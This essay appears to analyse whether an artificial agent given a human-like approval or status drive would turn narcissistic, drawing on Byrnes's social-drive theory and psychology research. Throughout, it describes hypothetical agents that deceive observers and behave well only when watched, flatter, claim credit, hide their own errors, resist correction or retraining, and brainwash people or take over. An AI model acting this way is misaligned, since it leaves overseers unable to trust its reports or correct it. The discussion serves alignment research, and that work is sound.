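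In an invented example, a friend counts as +1, an enemy as −1, and the director's pleasure as +1. If Martin's arousal is 3, her pleasure gives him a reward of 3 when he sees her as a friend and −3 when he sees her as an enemy. If a colleague who matters less to him showed the same pleasure, his arousal would be 1 and his reward would be 1 or −1.

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, divides the circuit's output into four rewards.

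| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like me, admire me and give me credit |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

The right-hand column needs no additional mechanism. When someone makes eye contact with Martin, the circuit fires strongly, and that person is probably thinking about him at that moment. Over many encounters, he learns to want people to feel good *about him*, not only to feel good.

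All four rewards can also come from thoughts. If Martin realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment, he enjoys it then. Byrnes thinks learned predictors make this possible by triggering the circuit in situations similar to the original ones.

The theory explains a lot with one circuit, but Byrnes concedes that there could just as well be "two or three or seven". Readers have raised cases that seem hard for it to explain, such as envy of a friend's success and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes now thinks envy begins as frustrated craving, which can then turn the friend into an enemy, and that guilt persists because some part of us still expects to be caught. One reader complained that he seemed to keep adding parts to the theory. Byrnes acknowledges the risk, and doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he could explain almost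 any result. For now, his theory is more useful for working out possibilities than for predicting what people will do.

### How Approval Reward produces status-seeking, pride and conformity

If other people's good feelings about us are rewarding, we will want to be liked and admired. Byrnes considers this the source of prestige-seeking. But a person can act on this desire without having prestige in mind. Someone who brings a friend good news may just enjoy her being pleased with him, and rise in her esteem as a side effect.

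Byrnes attributes dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared", which makes another person's fear or submission rewarding. This fits the finding that dominance and prestige are almost unrelated among students and athletes. On this account, engineers could copy the desire for prestige without the desire to intimidate.

Approval Reward also encourages people to follow norms, but mainly the norms of those they admire. Young teenagers, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Punishing people who break a norm can also bring approval, because it shows admired friends which side the punisher is on.

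Pride comes from imagined approval. If Martin's friends like baggy jeans, he can enjoy wearing a pair alone at home by briefly picturing their reaction. Byrnes thinks people may do something like this thousands of times a day without noticing, and that it shapes their self-image. A restless man who loves books will see his love of books as part of who he is and his restlessness as a nuisance if his friends admire reading, but he may see them the other way round if his friends admire long walks.

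Approval Reward covers both being liked (inclusion) and being admired (status), which psychologists treat separately. Combining them makes it harder to explain why grandiose narcissism is linked much more strongly to wanting status than to wanting inclusion.

### Byrnes's guess about narcissistic personality disorder

Byrnes once wrote that he was "at a total loss on narcissism". He also tried to explain NPD, along with depression and mania, in *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*. Valence is his term for how good or bad a thought seems to the person thinking it.

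He gave a different explanation in a comment to a reader after he introduced Approval Reward in November 2025. He suggests that NPD comes mainly from an unusually strong bodily reaction to other people's attention, such as eye contact. This reaction would make Approval Reward unusually strong, and he thinks the other main symptoms follow from that. If the reaction is strong enough to be unpleasant, the person may avoid attention instead, which he thinks leads to autism. He calls these ideas low-confidence "hot-takes" and says he learned most of what he knows about NPD from a handful of blog posts, videos and podcasts.

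He doesn't explain how the other symptoms would follow, and there is an obvious difficulty. A person who craves approval should be eager to please, but narcissistic people are often arrogant and quarrelsome. Byrnes's wider theory suggests an answer. In the equation, high arousal makes disapproval hurt more as well as making approval more enjoyable. Someone who reacts strongly to attention therefore has a strong motive to avoid feeling disapproval, and Byrnes lists several ways to do so. A person can:

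- pay no attention to the critic, or not really think of her as a person
- decide that she is unimportant
- see her as an enemy
- convince himself that she approves after all

Each of these resembles something narcissistic people do. When the director gives Martin's project to Leila, Martin might tell himself that the director secretly prefers his design, or that the director's opinion is worthless. He might also start to see Leila as an enemy. Her happiness would then bother him, and he would enjoy provoking her. In this way, a drive that makes most people cooperative could lead to both sides of grandiose narcissism, self-promotion and rivalry.

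Even so, this reasoning leaves out entitlement. Craving the director's praise is different from believing that she owes it, and the four rewards don't obviously turn the craving into the belief.

A reader asked how the theory distinguishes overt (grandiose) narcissism from covert (vulnerable) narcissism. Byrnes replied that he hadn't heard of the distinction and didn't know what to make of it. This omission is serious, because vulnerable narcissism looks more like an excess of Approval Reward than grandiose narcissism does. People high in vulnerable narcissism want both status and inclusion, and they are easily hurt by criticism.

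The same reader had assumed that narcissism is a way of coping with insecurity early in life, in which case a strong reaction to attention could be an effect of insecurity and not the root cause of narcissism. Byrnes generally prefers to explain personality by the strength of innate drives, because twin studies suggest that genes matter a great deal. The evidence about narcissism doesn't clearly favour either side. Narcissism is partly heritable, and the measured effects of parenting are small, but a heritable trait can still develop through experience. For example, a child who is born sensitive to rejection may have more experiences that feel like rejection.

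### An alternative: weak perspective-taking

Another writer on AI safety starts from psychopathy and reaches nearly the opposite diagnosis. The writer divides psychopathy into emotional detachment and antisocial behaviour. Emotional detachment, which correlates with NPD, covers superficial charm, lack of guilt and a belief in one's own superiority. Antisocial behaviour covers impulsiveness and disregard for rules. The writer traces each part mainly to a single fault, relying on one experiment for each.

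In the first experiment, published in 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man saw a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and had to say whether a given number matched the dots that either he or the figure could see. Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure sees a different number of dots, even though the figure is irrelevant, apparently because they take its perspective automatically. Men who scored higher on psychopathy were slowed less by the figure's view. But when they had to report what the figure saw, their own view interfered as much as it did for anyone else.

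The writer argues that people with this pattern can consider what others think and feel, but do so only when it suits them. Manipulating someone is easier if you don't automatically picture the harm. To avoid this, an AI would need to predict how each possible action would affect people, and take that prediction into account every time.

In the second experiment, from 2004, Blair and colleagues showed people eight numbers, ten times each. Pressing the space bar won between 1 and 2,000 points for some numbers and lost the same amounts for others. Psychopathic participants learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the others did, but they pressed more often for the losing ones. Larger losses reduced the other participants' mistakes but not theirs. The writer concludes that an AI must be able to learn from punishment as well as reward.

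Byrnes objects to describing these differences as deficits. Someone who dislikes scary films doesn't have a broken capacity to enjoy them. Psychopathic people may rarely take others' perspectives because they have never found it rewarding, and they may have kept pressing the space bar partly out of boredom and curiosity. He compares personality to a set of dials, some at unusual settings. If he is right, whether narcissism is a malfunction may depend partly on which settings we choose to call malfunctions.

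Neither experiment measured narcissism, and counting dots from another angle is very different from caring about someone. There is some evidence that an AI system can understand people's feelings without caring about them. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) found patterns of activity linked to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism inside Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, and strengthened them. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, but it remained just as able to work out what people were feeling. The change in its behavior was more than ten standard deviations, far larger than typical differences between groups of people. But language models learn largely by imitating human writing, and this one may have reproduced descriptions of callous people. The result is weak evidence about a machine with an innate drive for approval.

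### Opposite settings of the same dial

Byrnes explains sociopathy, an informal name for antisocial personality disorder, differently from NPD. He thinks one common form comes from low arousal. Arousal multiplies all four social rewards but not hunger or most other drives, so sociopathic people want food and excitement as much as others do but care little about anyone's feelings or opinions. That would explain why some of them readily play for pity, which would humiliate most people but doesn't bother them.

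In a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), a reader asked why sociopathic people still pursue status. Byrnes replied that they may have a strong drive to feel feared, or may want prestige for what it can get them.

Sociopathy and NPD might both involve weak Sympathy Reward and differ in Approval Reward, which is too weak in sociopathy and too strong in NPD. This would fit the evidence better than a difference in Approval Reward alone, which would make the two conditions rarely occur together. Emotional detachment correlates positively with NPD, and narcissism and psychopathy often occur together in the general population.

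The simple equation doesn't explain why arousal would strengthen one reward and not the other, since it implies that a person with high arousal should become more compassionate as well as more eager for praise. A possible answer comes from Byrnes's explanation of why compassion and the desire for admiration vary separately. He imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a person in the distance but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than she learns compassion.

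Phoebe resembles a narcissistic person, but her arousal is generally low. Byrnes tentatively predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers will have a stronger desire for status relative to their compassion. In his theory, a similar result can therefore come from either an unusually strong reaction to attention or a weak reaction to everything else.

Qualia Computing's *Social Anhedonia Considered Selfish* (2025) proposes something close to the second route. It suggests that narcissistic people get little pleasure from ordinary company and that only admiration is intense enough for them to notice, much as someone who can barely taste food reaches for the strongest hot sauce.

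### How the explanations fit the evidence

Clinical descriptions of NPD give Byrnes's guess some support. Zimmerman writes in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)* that patients have trouble regulating their self-esteem, so they need praise and connections with special people. The theory predicts a craving for the company of special people, because Approval Reward should be strongest when the approving person seems important. Zimmerman adds that patients devalue others to maintain their sense of superiority, which fits the idea that they protect themselves from disapproval by deciding that critics don't matter.

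People with NPD vary more than these descriptions suggest. According to a review quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, they "may be grandiose or self-loathing, extraverted or socially isolated". Byrnes also distinguishes NPD from everyday narcissism, citing a study in which patients scored no higher than others on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. That study may not be typical, since the Geneva outpatients with NPD did score higher, but evidence about everyday narcissism is still only a rough guide to NPD.

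Evidence on arousal in people with narcissistic traits is mixed. In *Wired for Worship*, Dashnaw discusses a 2024 study by Koskinen and colleagues in which narcissistic traits predicted higher bodily arousal when people talked about themselves. This fits a strong reaction to attention, although people may also get excited about a favourite subject. In a related experiment by the same group, grandiose storytellers sweated more when a listener was distracted. This result is harder to interpret, because a simple version of the theory predicts less arousal when the listener pays less attention, unless the storytellers took the lack of interest as disapproval.

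More direct evidence suggests the opposite. *Tuned out, not drawn in* (Zhou, Angus and colleagues, 2026) measured the brain's response to social rewards and to money, and found reduced sensitivity to social reward in narcissism. If narcissistic people find approval unusually rewarding, their response should be stronger than average. This fits the hot-sauce theory better, but it doesn't rule out Byrnes's. A social reward in a laboratory task may be too trivial to matter to someone who wants admiration from important people. Byrnes was also trying to explain the disorder, not the trait.

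People's reports of what they want give each theory some support. In one of Mahadevan and Jordan's samples, the wish for status was more strongly linked to grandiose narcissism than to psychopathy, as Byrnes's theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that sociopathic people should care little about prestige for its own sake, and people higher in psychopathy still tended to want status more. They may want prestige as a means to other things, but a questionnaire about wanting to be important can't show whether they do.

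Weak perspective-taking explains the callous side of narcissism better than it explains the craving for admiration. A person who doesn't automatically consider what others think has little reason to be hurt by their opinion of him. Too much Approval Reward explains both the craving and the hurt, but it explains why narcissistic people exploit others only when combined with weak sympathy. Neither weak perspective-taking nor too much Approval Reward explains entitlement.

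### The settings in a machine

Programmers would choose how strong these rewards are in a machine. Byrnes would probably leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward, for instance by making the machine treat everyone as a friend. That would keep it from coming to see a critic as an enemy. But he worries that a machine that never felt spite might misread people who do, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

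Removing the hostile rewards wouldn't stop the machine from ignoring a critic, discounting her or deciding that she secretly approved. Programmers would also need a substitute for arousal, because something has to determine how much weight the machine gives each person's feelings. If that weight rose too steeply whenever someone paid attention to the machine, Approval Reward could overwhelm Sympathy Reward even though both were present.

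The same imbalance could arise without a coding mistake, through the kind of learning that made Phoebe's desire for admiration stronger than her compassion. A machine that met people mainly in conversation would nearly always meet them while they were thinking about it, so it would get constant practice at wanting their approval and very little at caring about people who weren't talking to it. If Byrnes is right about how the two motives develop, its designers would have to let it watch people who didn't know it was there to prevent this.

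## Would a faulty copy be narcissistic? The competing answers

Narcissism is one possible result of copying the human status drive badly. The machine might instead be indifferent to people or flatter them, and with a careful enough design it might turn out well. Some scientists think the worry rests on a mistake about intelligence. All of these answers are predictions from theory, most of it Byrnes's.

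### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador think people fear ambitious machines because they confuse intelligence with wanting power. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Our ancestors competed for rank and intelligence helped them win, but machines have no such ancestry. Even among intelligent animals, intelligence and the drive to dominate are only loosely linked. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance.

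The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accuses people who predict robot takeovers of projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he suggests that a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker also wrote there that he knew of no projects to build an AGI. Astera, where Byrnes works, now has one. But the point about motives doesn't depend on machines staying weak. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, and ThePrint quotes him repeating his view of domination.

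The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun and Zador in a 2019 exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagines a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot has no desire for power.

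Zador replied that the toy problem leaves out the risk of attacking people. If pressing the button provokes retaliation that stops the robot with probability *q*, the robot should press it only when *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun thought that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Russell pointed out that Facebook had once maximised clicks and then had to stop, so clever engineers do choose bad goals.

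Russell's robot may be dangerous, but it isn't narcissistic, because it doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. His argument supports a fear of callous machines. LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right that a machine won't crave admiration just because it is clever, but they are writing about domination, which differs from status, and about motives that nobody deliberately gave the machine.

Their argument therefore doesn't cover a machine whose engineers deliberately give it social drives, and LeCun has proposed such a machine. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment* describes his design, in which hard-wired drives could make a machine feel "good" when it interacts with people or perceives joy in them. Fortune (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to become power-hungry and wants companies to build in "maternal instincts". According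 to The Decoder, LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own proposal, which includes empathy and subservience to humans.

Neither calls for a machine that wants status. But a reward for other people's joy is close to Sympathy Reward, so anyone following LeCun's plan would also have to ask what a faulty copy of a human drive would do.

### Agents with no approval drive

Byrnes expects callous indifference, not narcissism, from a machine that learns by reinforcement. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that such a machine will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. He doesn't expect them to do so by default, because nobody yet knows how, Approval Reward is unlike the reward functions in published research, and competition between developers may discourage them from trying.

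A machine without Approval Reward wouldn't feel superior to anyone. Unlike a narcissistic person, who needs an audience, it would treat people like any other mechanism in its surroundings and deceive them whenever that helped.

A failed attempt to copy Approval Reward could produce much the same result as leaving the drive out altogether. Suppose engineers want a robot to take pride in following rules, so they secretly press a reward button whenever they notice it following one. Byrnes predicts that the robot will instead acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", and will be ready to deceive. The robot gets the reward only when someone is watching, so it has no reason to follow a rule that nobody will check.

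Human Approval Reward also responds to imagined approval and disapproval, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes compares this part of the reward function to a mind-reader. Engineers who mistook the button for something equivalent to human Approval Reward would get a robot that performs for its observers.

The copy could also fail at recognising people. If a machine's detectors for faces and voices missed some people, it could care no more about them than most of us care about bacteria, even with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward both working. If the detectors instead mistook teddy bears for people, the machine would spend resources on the bears' welfare.

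Language models, by contrast, learn largely by imitating people, so they already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Byrnes does not take a position on whether this behaviour will last as they become more powerful.

### Learning to please

If programmers simply reward a machine for winning people's approval, flattery becomes a more obvious danger. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* distinguishes approval now from approval later. Byrnes imagines asking an AGI for a plan to make more powerful AI safe. If its reward depends on how pleased people are with the answer that day, it will look for a plan that sounds convincing. Such a plan may not work, since AI safety experts disagree and some must already believe in plans that won't.

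Waiting to see how the plan turns out doesn't solve this, because a machine that wants people to be pleased *eventually* has a reason to control what they will think by then. Byrnes expects such a machine to try to take over and brainwash people.

Byrnes doesn't think that teaching the machine to see itself as helpful would be enough either. Most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps arguing with them after they have offered to "agree to disagree", so a machine that shared the ordinary idea of helpfulness would let mistakes pass. Flattery does less harm where people can check the work, but he doubts that they can do so for the most important tasks.

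Flattery and narcissism can both come from Approval Reward, even though a flatterer gives compliments and a narcissist wants them. Approval Reward covers being liked as well as being admired, so an agent will learn to flatter or to boast depending on whether it wins approval by being agreeable or by being impressive.

Which of these it learns would depend on its training. People who want help with a task will probably respond better to praise of their ideas than to a machine's praise of itself. But self-promotion works best on strangers and tends to lower people's status later. A machine that met each person only once would get the early reward without the later loss, so it might learn to praise the user's question and exaggerate its own work in the same conversation.

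### How a status drive could lose its limits

The simplest argument that narcissism is likely is that healthy ambition seems to need several things besides a wish for status, including concern for others and a willingness to judge oneself by the evidence. The wish for status can exist without them, so an engineer who copied it but failed to copy one of the others would get ambition without one of its limits.

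Suppose there are four such parts, and an engineer has an 80% chance of copying each one correctly. If the chances are independent, all four will be right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These invented numbers illustrate how several fairly reliable steps can produce an unreliable result.

This argument gives us more reason to doubt that the copy would have healthy ambition than to expect it to be narcissistic. A machine with something missing could go wrong in many ways, and the engineer might also miscopy the wish for status itself. To predict narcissism, we need a reason to expect the particular faults that would produce it.

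Byrnes provides part of an answer in his account of how people come to take pride in things. He imagines Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the "person-first" pathway, Bob admires people who love wine, and he becomes proud of knowing about wine because that knowledge wins their real or imagined approval.

Programmers might try to use this pathway to make a machine honest by choosing someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, and making the machine care about his approval. But they couldn't easily control which of Hugh's preferences it learned to satisfy. Hugh would sometimes approve because the machine had been honest and sometimes because it had only seemed honest. His expressed approval would be the only thing these occasions all had in common.

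Byrnes also thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how honest the machine *seems*, and a machine that is learning to predict his reactions will soon learn this. The result would be something like an ordinary status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". Programmers could prevent this if the machine first learned to win approval honestly and they then stopped that part of its learning, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

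The resulting machine promotes itself and exploits people, but it is not yet narcissistic. It knows that it is fooling Hugh, and nothing in the argument implies that it feels superior or thinks he owes it praise. It sounds more like a Machiavellian person, who manipulates others without necessarily having a grand opinion of himself.

The machine might come to believe its own story if it also found imagined approval rewarding, because overestimating Hugh's opinion of it would then be rewarding. But it would need to predict Hugh accurately to impress him, which would discourage self-deception. People face the same conflict, and many still overrate themselves. An inflated self-view is therefore plausible in a machine, but entitlement is still unexplained.

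Great power could make even a non-narcissistic wish for admiration dangerous. Byrnes imagines an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligent machine that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The pessimist also thinks Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another.

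The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and this doesn't make them want to brainwash the character. Wanting to be *worthy* of approval is different from wanting to cause it. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Pride built on curiosity

Designers could avoid some of these faults. They could leave out the rewards for hurting and provoking enemies, as Byrnes suggests. He thinks the machine could still act against bullies, since it could plan and feel sympathy for their victims. Designers could also choose whose approval counts, by having software recognise the chosen people on video. This would give them much more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire.

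Byrnes prefers a second pathway, which he calls "desire-first", because he thinks it would make the machine's pride more reliable. In this pathway, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine. He enjoys hearing other people talk about it and comes to admire them. Their approval then matters to him, and because they respect connoisseurs, he becomes proud of being one. His pride is based on something he would enjoy even without an audience.

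Byrnes would replace the love of wine with a love of understanding. A machine that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed working things out might come to admire honest, clear thinkers and take pride in being one. Without that pride, curiosity wouldn't be enough. Any agent with goals has reason to understand its surroundings, but it could still hide what it learned or lie about it.

He bases the idea partly on introspection about his own character, which is weak evidence either way. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He also asks whether he is "narcissistically drawn" to building an AGI in his own likeness, and decides that he is probably just comfortable with what he knows.

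If the pathway worked, it would give the machine a source of worth other than rank, which healthy ambition seems to need. But pride in one's insight can go wrong too. Narcissistic people are often proud of their intelligence and tend to overrate it. A machine with a very strong Approval Reward might come to care more about seeming insightful than about finding things out.

The details of the pathway are also unsettled. Byrnes thinks people sometimes enjoy sharing an interest because their own excitement spills over into how they imagine the listener feels. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share our tastes, which a very intelligent machine would soon correct. He now suspects it comes from interference between thoughts, which might persist in such a machine, but he is unsure.

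Sympathy Reward needs careful adjustment as well. Byrnes thinks a machine with nothing to balance this reward might strap everyone to tables and keep them blissful on heroin drips. If the reward were extremely weak, it would make no difference. Some strength in between should work, but nobody knows what it is. Byrnes calls a truth-seeking AGI of this kind his favourite plan, but he also hates it and expects it to fail. So he argues only that healthy pride may be possible.

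### An illustration: sharing the credit

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent and an engineer, Priya, have designed a water pump. The central idea was hers, and the agent did the calculations. While Priya is out of the room, their manager asks the agent who did what. The agent can report accurately, claim the idea as its own, or give Priya credit for everything. It chooses whichever brings the most reward:

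reward = approval strength × manager's approval + sympathy strength × Priya's happiness

An accurate report earns 2 units of the manager's approval and puts Priya's happiness at 2. Claiming the idea earns 4 units of approval, because the agent looks brilliant, but puts Priya's happiness at −3. Giving her all the credit earns no approval and puts her happiness at 3. Both strengths start at 1, so the accurate report has the highest score, 4.

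The table changes one element at a time, except in the last row, which removes both rewards. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

| Change to the agent | Accurate report | Claims the idea | Gives Priya all the credit | What the behaviour resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **4** | 1 | 3 | Healthy ambition |
| Approval four times as strong | 10 | **13** | 3 | Dishonest self-promotion |
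| Sympathy absent | 2 | **4** | 0 | Exploiting a colleague for status |
| Approval absent | 2 | −3 | **3** | Kindness without honesty |
| Wrong people's approval | 3 | **4** | 3 | Showing off to a bad audience |
| Self-assessment deaf to evidence | 4 | **5** | 3 | Sincere overclaiming |
| Both rewards absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Callous indifference |

In the row for the wrong people's approval, the agent ignores the manager and cares about online followers who admire lone inventors. These followers give it 7 units of approval for claiming the idea and 1 for an accurate report. If they admired modesty instead, the agent might give the credit away.

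The agent that ignores evidence isn't lying, because it has convinced itself that the idea was its own, whatever the project notes show. It expects Priya to agree and to be mildly pleased by the pump's success, so it counts her happiness as 1 instead of −3. The agent with neither reward doesn't care about anyone's opinion or feelings, so it will say whatever serves its other goals.

Each of four faults leads the agent to claim Priya's idea, so we couldn't tell which one it had from seeing it take the credit. If Priya walked in, the agent with the strong approval drive might start praising her, because her opinion of it would now count too, but the agent that thought the idea was its own would have no reason to.

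None of these faults alone produces all of narcissism. Too much approval produces the craving for admiration, and a lack of sympathy makes exploitation easy. Poor self-assessment comes closest to entitlement, because the agent sincerely believes it deserves the credit. If the faults are independent, a machine is less likely to have all three than to have any one of them.

The faults may not be independent, though. An agent that found disapproval very painful might protect itself by ignoring critics and overrating itself, so one fault could lead to the others. The likelihood of narcissism depends heavily on whether this happens, which nobody has tested.

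The example also helps explain why Byrnes emphasizes pride so much. The agent with no faults is honest only because honesty scores higher. If claiming the idea earned 8 units of approval instead of 4, it would score 5 and beat the accurate report. But if the agent took pride in honesty, it would imagine disapproval whenever it lied, even if nobody found out. If that lowered the score by 5, claiming the idea would score 0.

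This pride comes from Approval Reward, so strengthening the reward also strengthens the pride. With approval four times as strong, and the original 4 units for claiming the idea, the lie would score −7 (16 − 3 − 20) and the accurate report 10, which can make the agent more honest. An agent that only wanted to *seem* honest would lose nothing by a lie it expected to get away with, so the same increase would make it more eager to lie. Pride in honesty wouldn't help the agent that had misjudged its own part in the work, because that agent doesn't think it is lying.

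### What the rate of narcissism in people can tell us

A quicker way to estimate the risk is to look at how common NPD is in people. Nearly everyone wants status to some extent, but NPD probably affects only one or two people in a hundred. If the human drive so rarely leads to the disorder, perhaps a rough copy of that drive would rarely do so either.

But people vary around a complete design that evolution has long tested. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes notes that innate drives are much stronger in some people than in others, so one person may care far more about admiration than another. Nearly everyone still has the other human drives and grows up in a human body among other people. A machine with badly copied human drives might lack one altogether, or have one that responds to the wrong things, so we can infer little about it from how common narcissism is in people.

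The same objection applies to anyone who uses the figure to argue that narcissism is a serious risk. A miscopied machine isn't a random draw from the human population, so its chance of being narcissistic could be far below or far above 2%. The figure also counts only people who meet the criteria for a clinical disorder. Narcissism as a trait has no natural cut-off, so we can't say what percentage of people are "narcissistic" without choosing one.

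The human rate would be more useful if a machine had every human drive and differed from us only in their strength. Even then, its designers wouldn't choose the strengths at random. Byrnes fears that developers will use whatever reward function leads to the most impressive publication. If they also judged their machines by first impressions, they might favour a self-promoting one, much as job interviewers tend to favour narcissistic people.

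A company can also run the same design on thousands of computers. A 2% rate of the disorder among people means that about 2 in every 100 have it, but a 2% chance that a design is narcissistic means a 2% chance that every copy starts out that way.

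## How a status-driven artificial agent might react to correction

A faulty status drive would be less dangerous if people could correct the agent that had it. They could correct it by telling it that it has made an error, giving it an instruction, or changing its motives, for instance by rewriting its reward function and retraining it.

Experiments have tested how narcissistic people react to error reports and instructions, but not how they react to having their motives changed, because nobody can directly reduce an adult's wish for admiration. A therapist can try to persuade a patient to want it less, but the patient can stop attending. We can therefore use evidence about people to reason about how an agent might react to an error report or an instruction, but we have only theory about how it might react to a change in its motives.

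### An agent whose published result is wrong

Suppose an agent that wants status publishes a finding that a new coating makes solar panels produce 20% more power. Ana, an engineer, repeats the analysis and tells the agent that it counted some measurements twice. Without the duplicates, the gain is 3%.

If threatened egotism works in machines as it does in people, the agent will attack Ana's competence, because that makes it easier to reject her verdict and keep thinking highly of its work. For example, it might publish a list of mistakes in her old papers. The agent would react this way only if it found it unpleasant to think less of itself, as an agent with a reward for imagined approval probably would.

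The metacognitive model predicts a calmer reply. One mistake barely changes the agent's estimate of its own ability, so it isn't upset. It says a few duplicates are a detail and moves on. Asking it what it should have done differently might help, since a similar prompt helped narcissistic people learn.

If Ana finds an error in an entitled agent's paper, the agent might accept her arithmetic and still refuse to act on it. It might feel that people owe it some trust after a hundred good results, and complain that nobody checks other researchers this closely. Its resistance should grow if Ana tells it to withdraw the paper by Friday, because she is then giving it an instruction as well as reporting an error. Threatening to switch it off may not help much, since entitled people complied less than others even when they were sure they would be punished.

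If an agent that craves approval notices the duplicates before Ana writes, it has a reason to hide them, because it would lose admiration by admitting the mistake. Once she has written to report them, the quickest way to regain her good opinion is to thank her and withdraw the paper, so it would do that even if she were wrong.

An agent with healthy ambition also wants admiration, but for results that hold up. It checks the data, publishes a correction and gives Ana credit for spotting the mistake.

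The table extends these predictions to two other situations. The predictions are inferences from theories about people, and nobody has tested them on an agent with a status drive.

| Account | Ana is right | Ana is mistaken | The agent finds an error nobody else has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened egotism | Attacks her | Attacks her | May fix it quietly, as nobody has challenged it |
| Metacognitive model | Dismisses her | Dismisses her | Thinks it trivial |
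| Entitlement | Calls her demand unfair | Calls her demand unfair | May fix it, as nobody has demanded it |
| Hunger for approval | Apologises and revises | Apologises and revises | Hides it |
| Healthy ambition | Checks and revises | Checks and explains why the result stands | Reports it |

An agent that seeks approval is hard to tell from a healthy one when a correction is right, because both revise their work. Researchers could send the agent a false complaint to see whether it gives in, or plant an error that only the agent is likely to find and see whether it reports it. The second test matters more for safety, since people can't correct mistakes they never hear about.

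### Why deference feels natural to people

AI safety researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it willingly lets people correct it or switch it off. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that corrigibility seems natural to most people because they have Approval Reward. He quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks that normal people would change how they were helping someone if that person disliked it. Byrnes agrees, since people care what those they help think of them and take pride in being considerate. An agent that cared only about the outcome would treat the objection as an obstacle.

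According to Byrnes, people accept changes to their own motives because their views about what they *ought* to want come mostly from what their friends and idols would admire. This gives them no special reason to preserve their present desires. If a man's friends admire people who outgrow their old opinions, he will want to outgrow his. An agent that only wants to cure cancer, by contrast, should resist retraining, because if it stopped wanting a cure, it would also stop working on one.

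Approval Reward could give an artificial agent a reason to defer to correction, but only if the agent values the approval of whoever is correcting it. An agent that protected itself from criticism by deciding that its critics were unimportant would lose that reason, even with a strong Approval Reward.

To welcome correction, the agent would also have to see the change as admirable. Byrnes points out that we call ourselves open-minded when we change our views but call other people flip-floppers when they do. A status-driven agent might welcome retraining if it expected people to admire the new version, and resist it if it saw it as a public demotion.

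Correction could also backfire if the agent wants to *seem* improved. Humility, like honesty, may be harder to learn than to imitate. If engineers retrain the agent and then check whether it sounds modest, they could reward it for hiding the motive they were trying to remove.

### When the agent far outstrips its judges

Deference may also depend on how powerful the agent is. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a pessimist who thinks that Approval Reward works only among people who can catch one another. The pessimist uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least possible. The pessimist argues that a far more capable machine could think of lies that nobody had a realistic chance of discovering, so this fear wouldn't stop it from lying.

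The optimist answers that Byrnes takes pride in his honesty, so he mainly fears falling short of his own standard, even in private. The optimist thinks this is very different from a fear of getting caught. A ruthless machine that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a plan good enough to succeed.

The pessimist doubts that such pride lasts on its own. People can start behaving erratically or badly when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power, so perhaps their pride lasts only if they occasionally have a real encounter with someone who might catch them. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need these encounters, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in a machine.

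Lee is a weak example because, as the optimist admits, his power had limits, and because one leader can't show what usually happens. The distinction between pride and fear is more persuasive. Many people behave well when nobody could find out, so the pessimist can't be right that all good conduct depends on the risk of exposure. But all the examples come from people who grew up among others of roughly equal power, so while they show that a mind can have this kind of pride, they don't show that it would survive in a machine with no equals.

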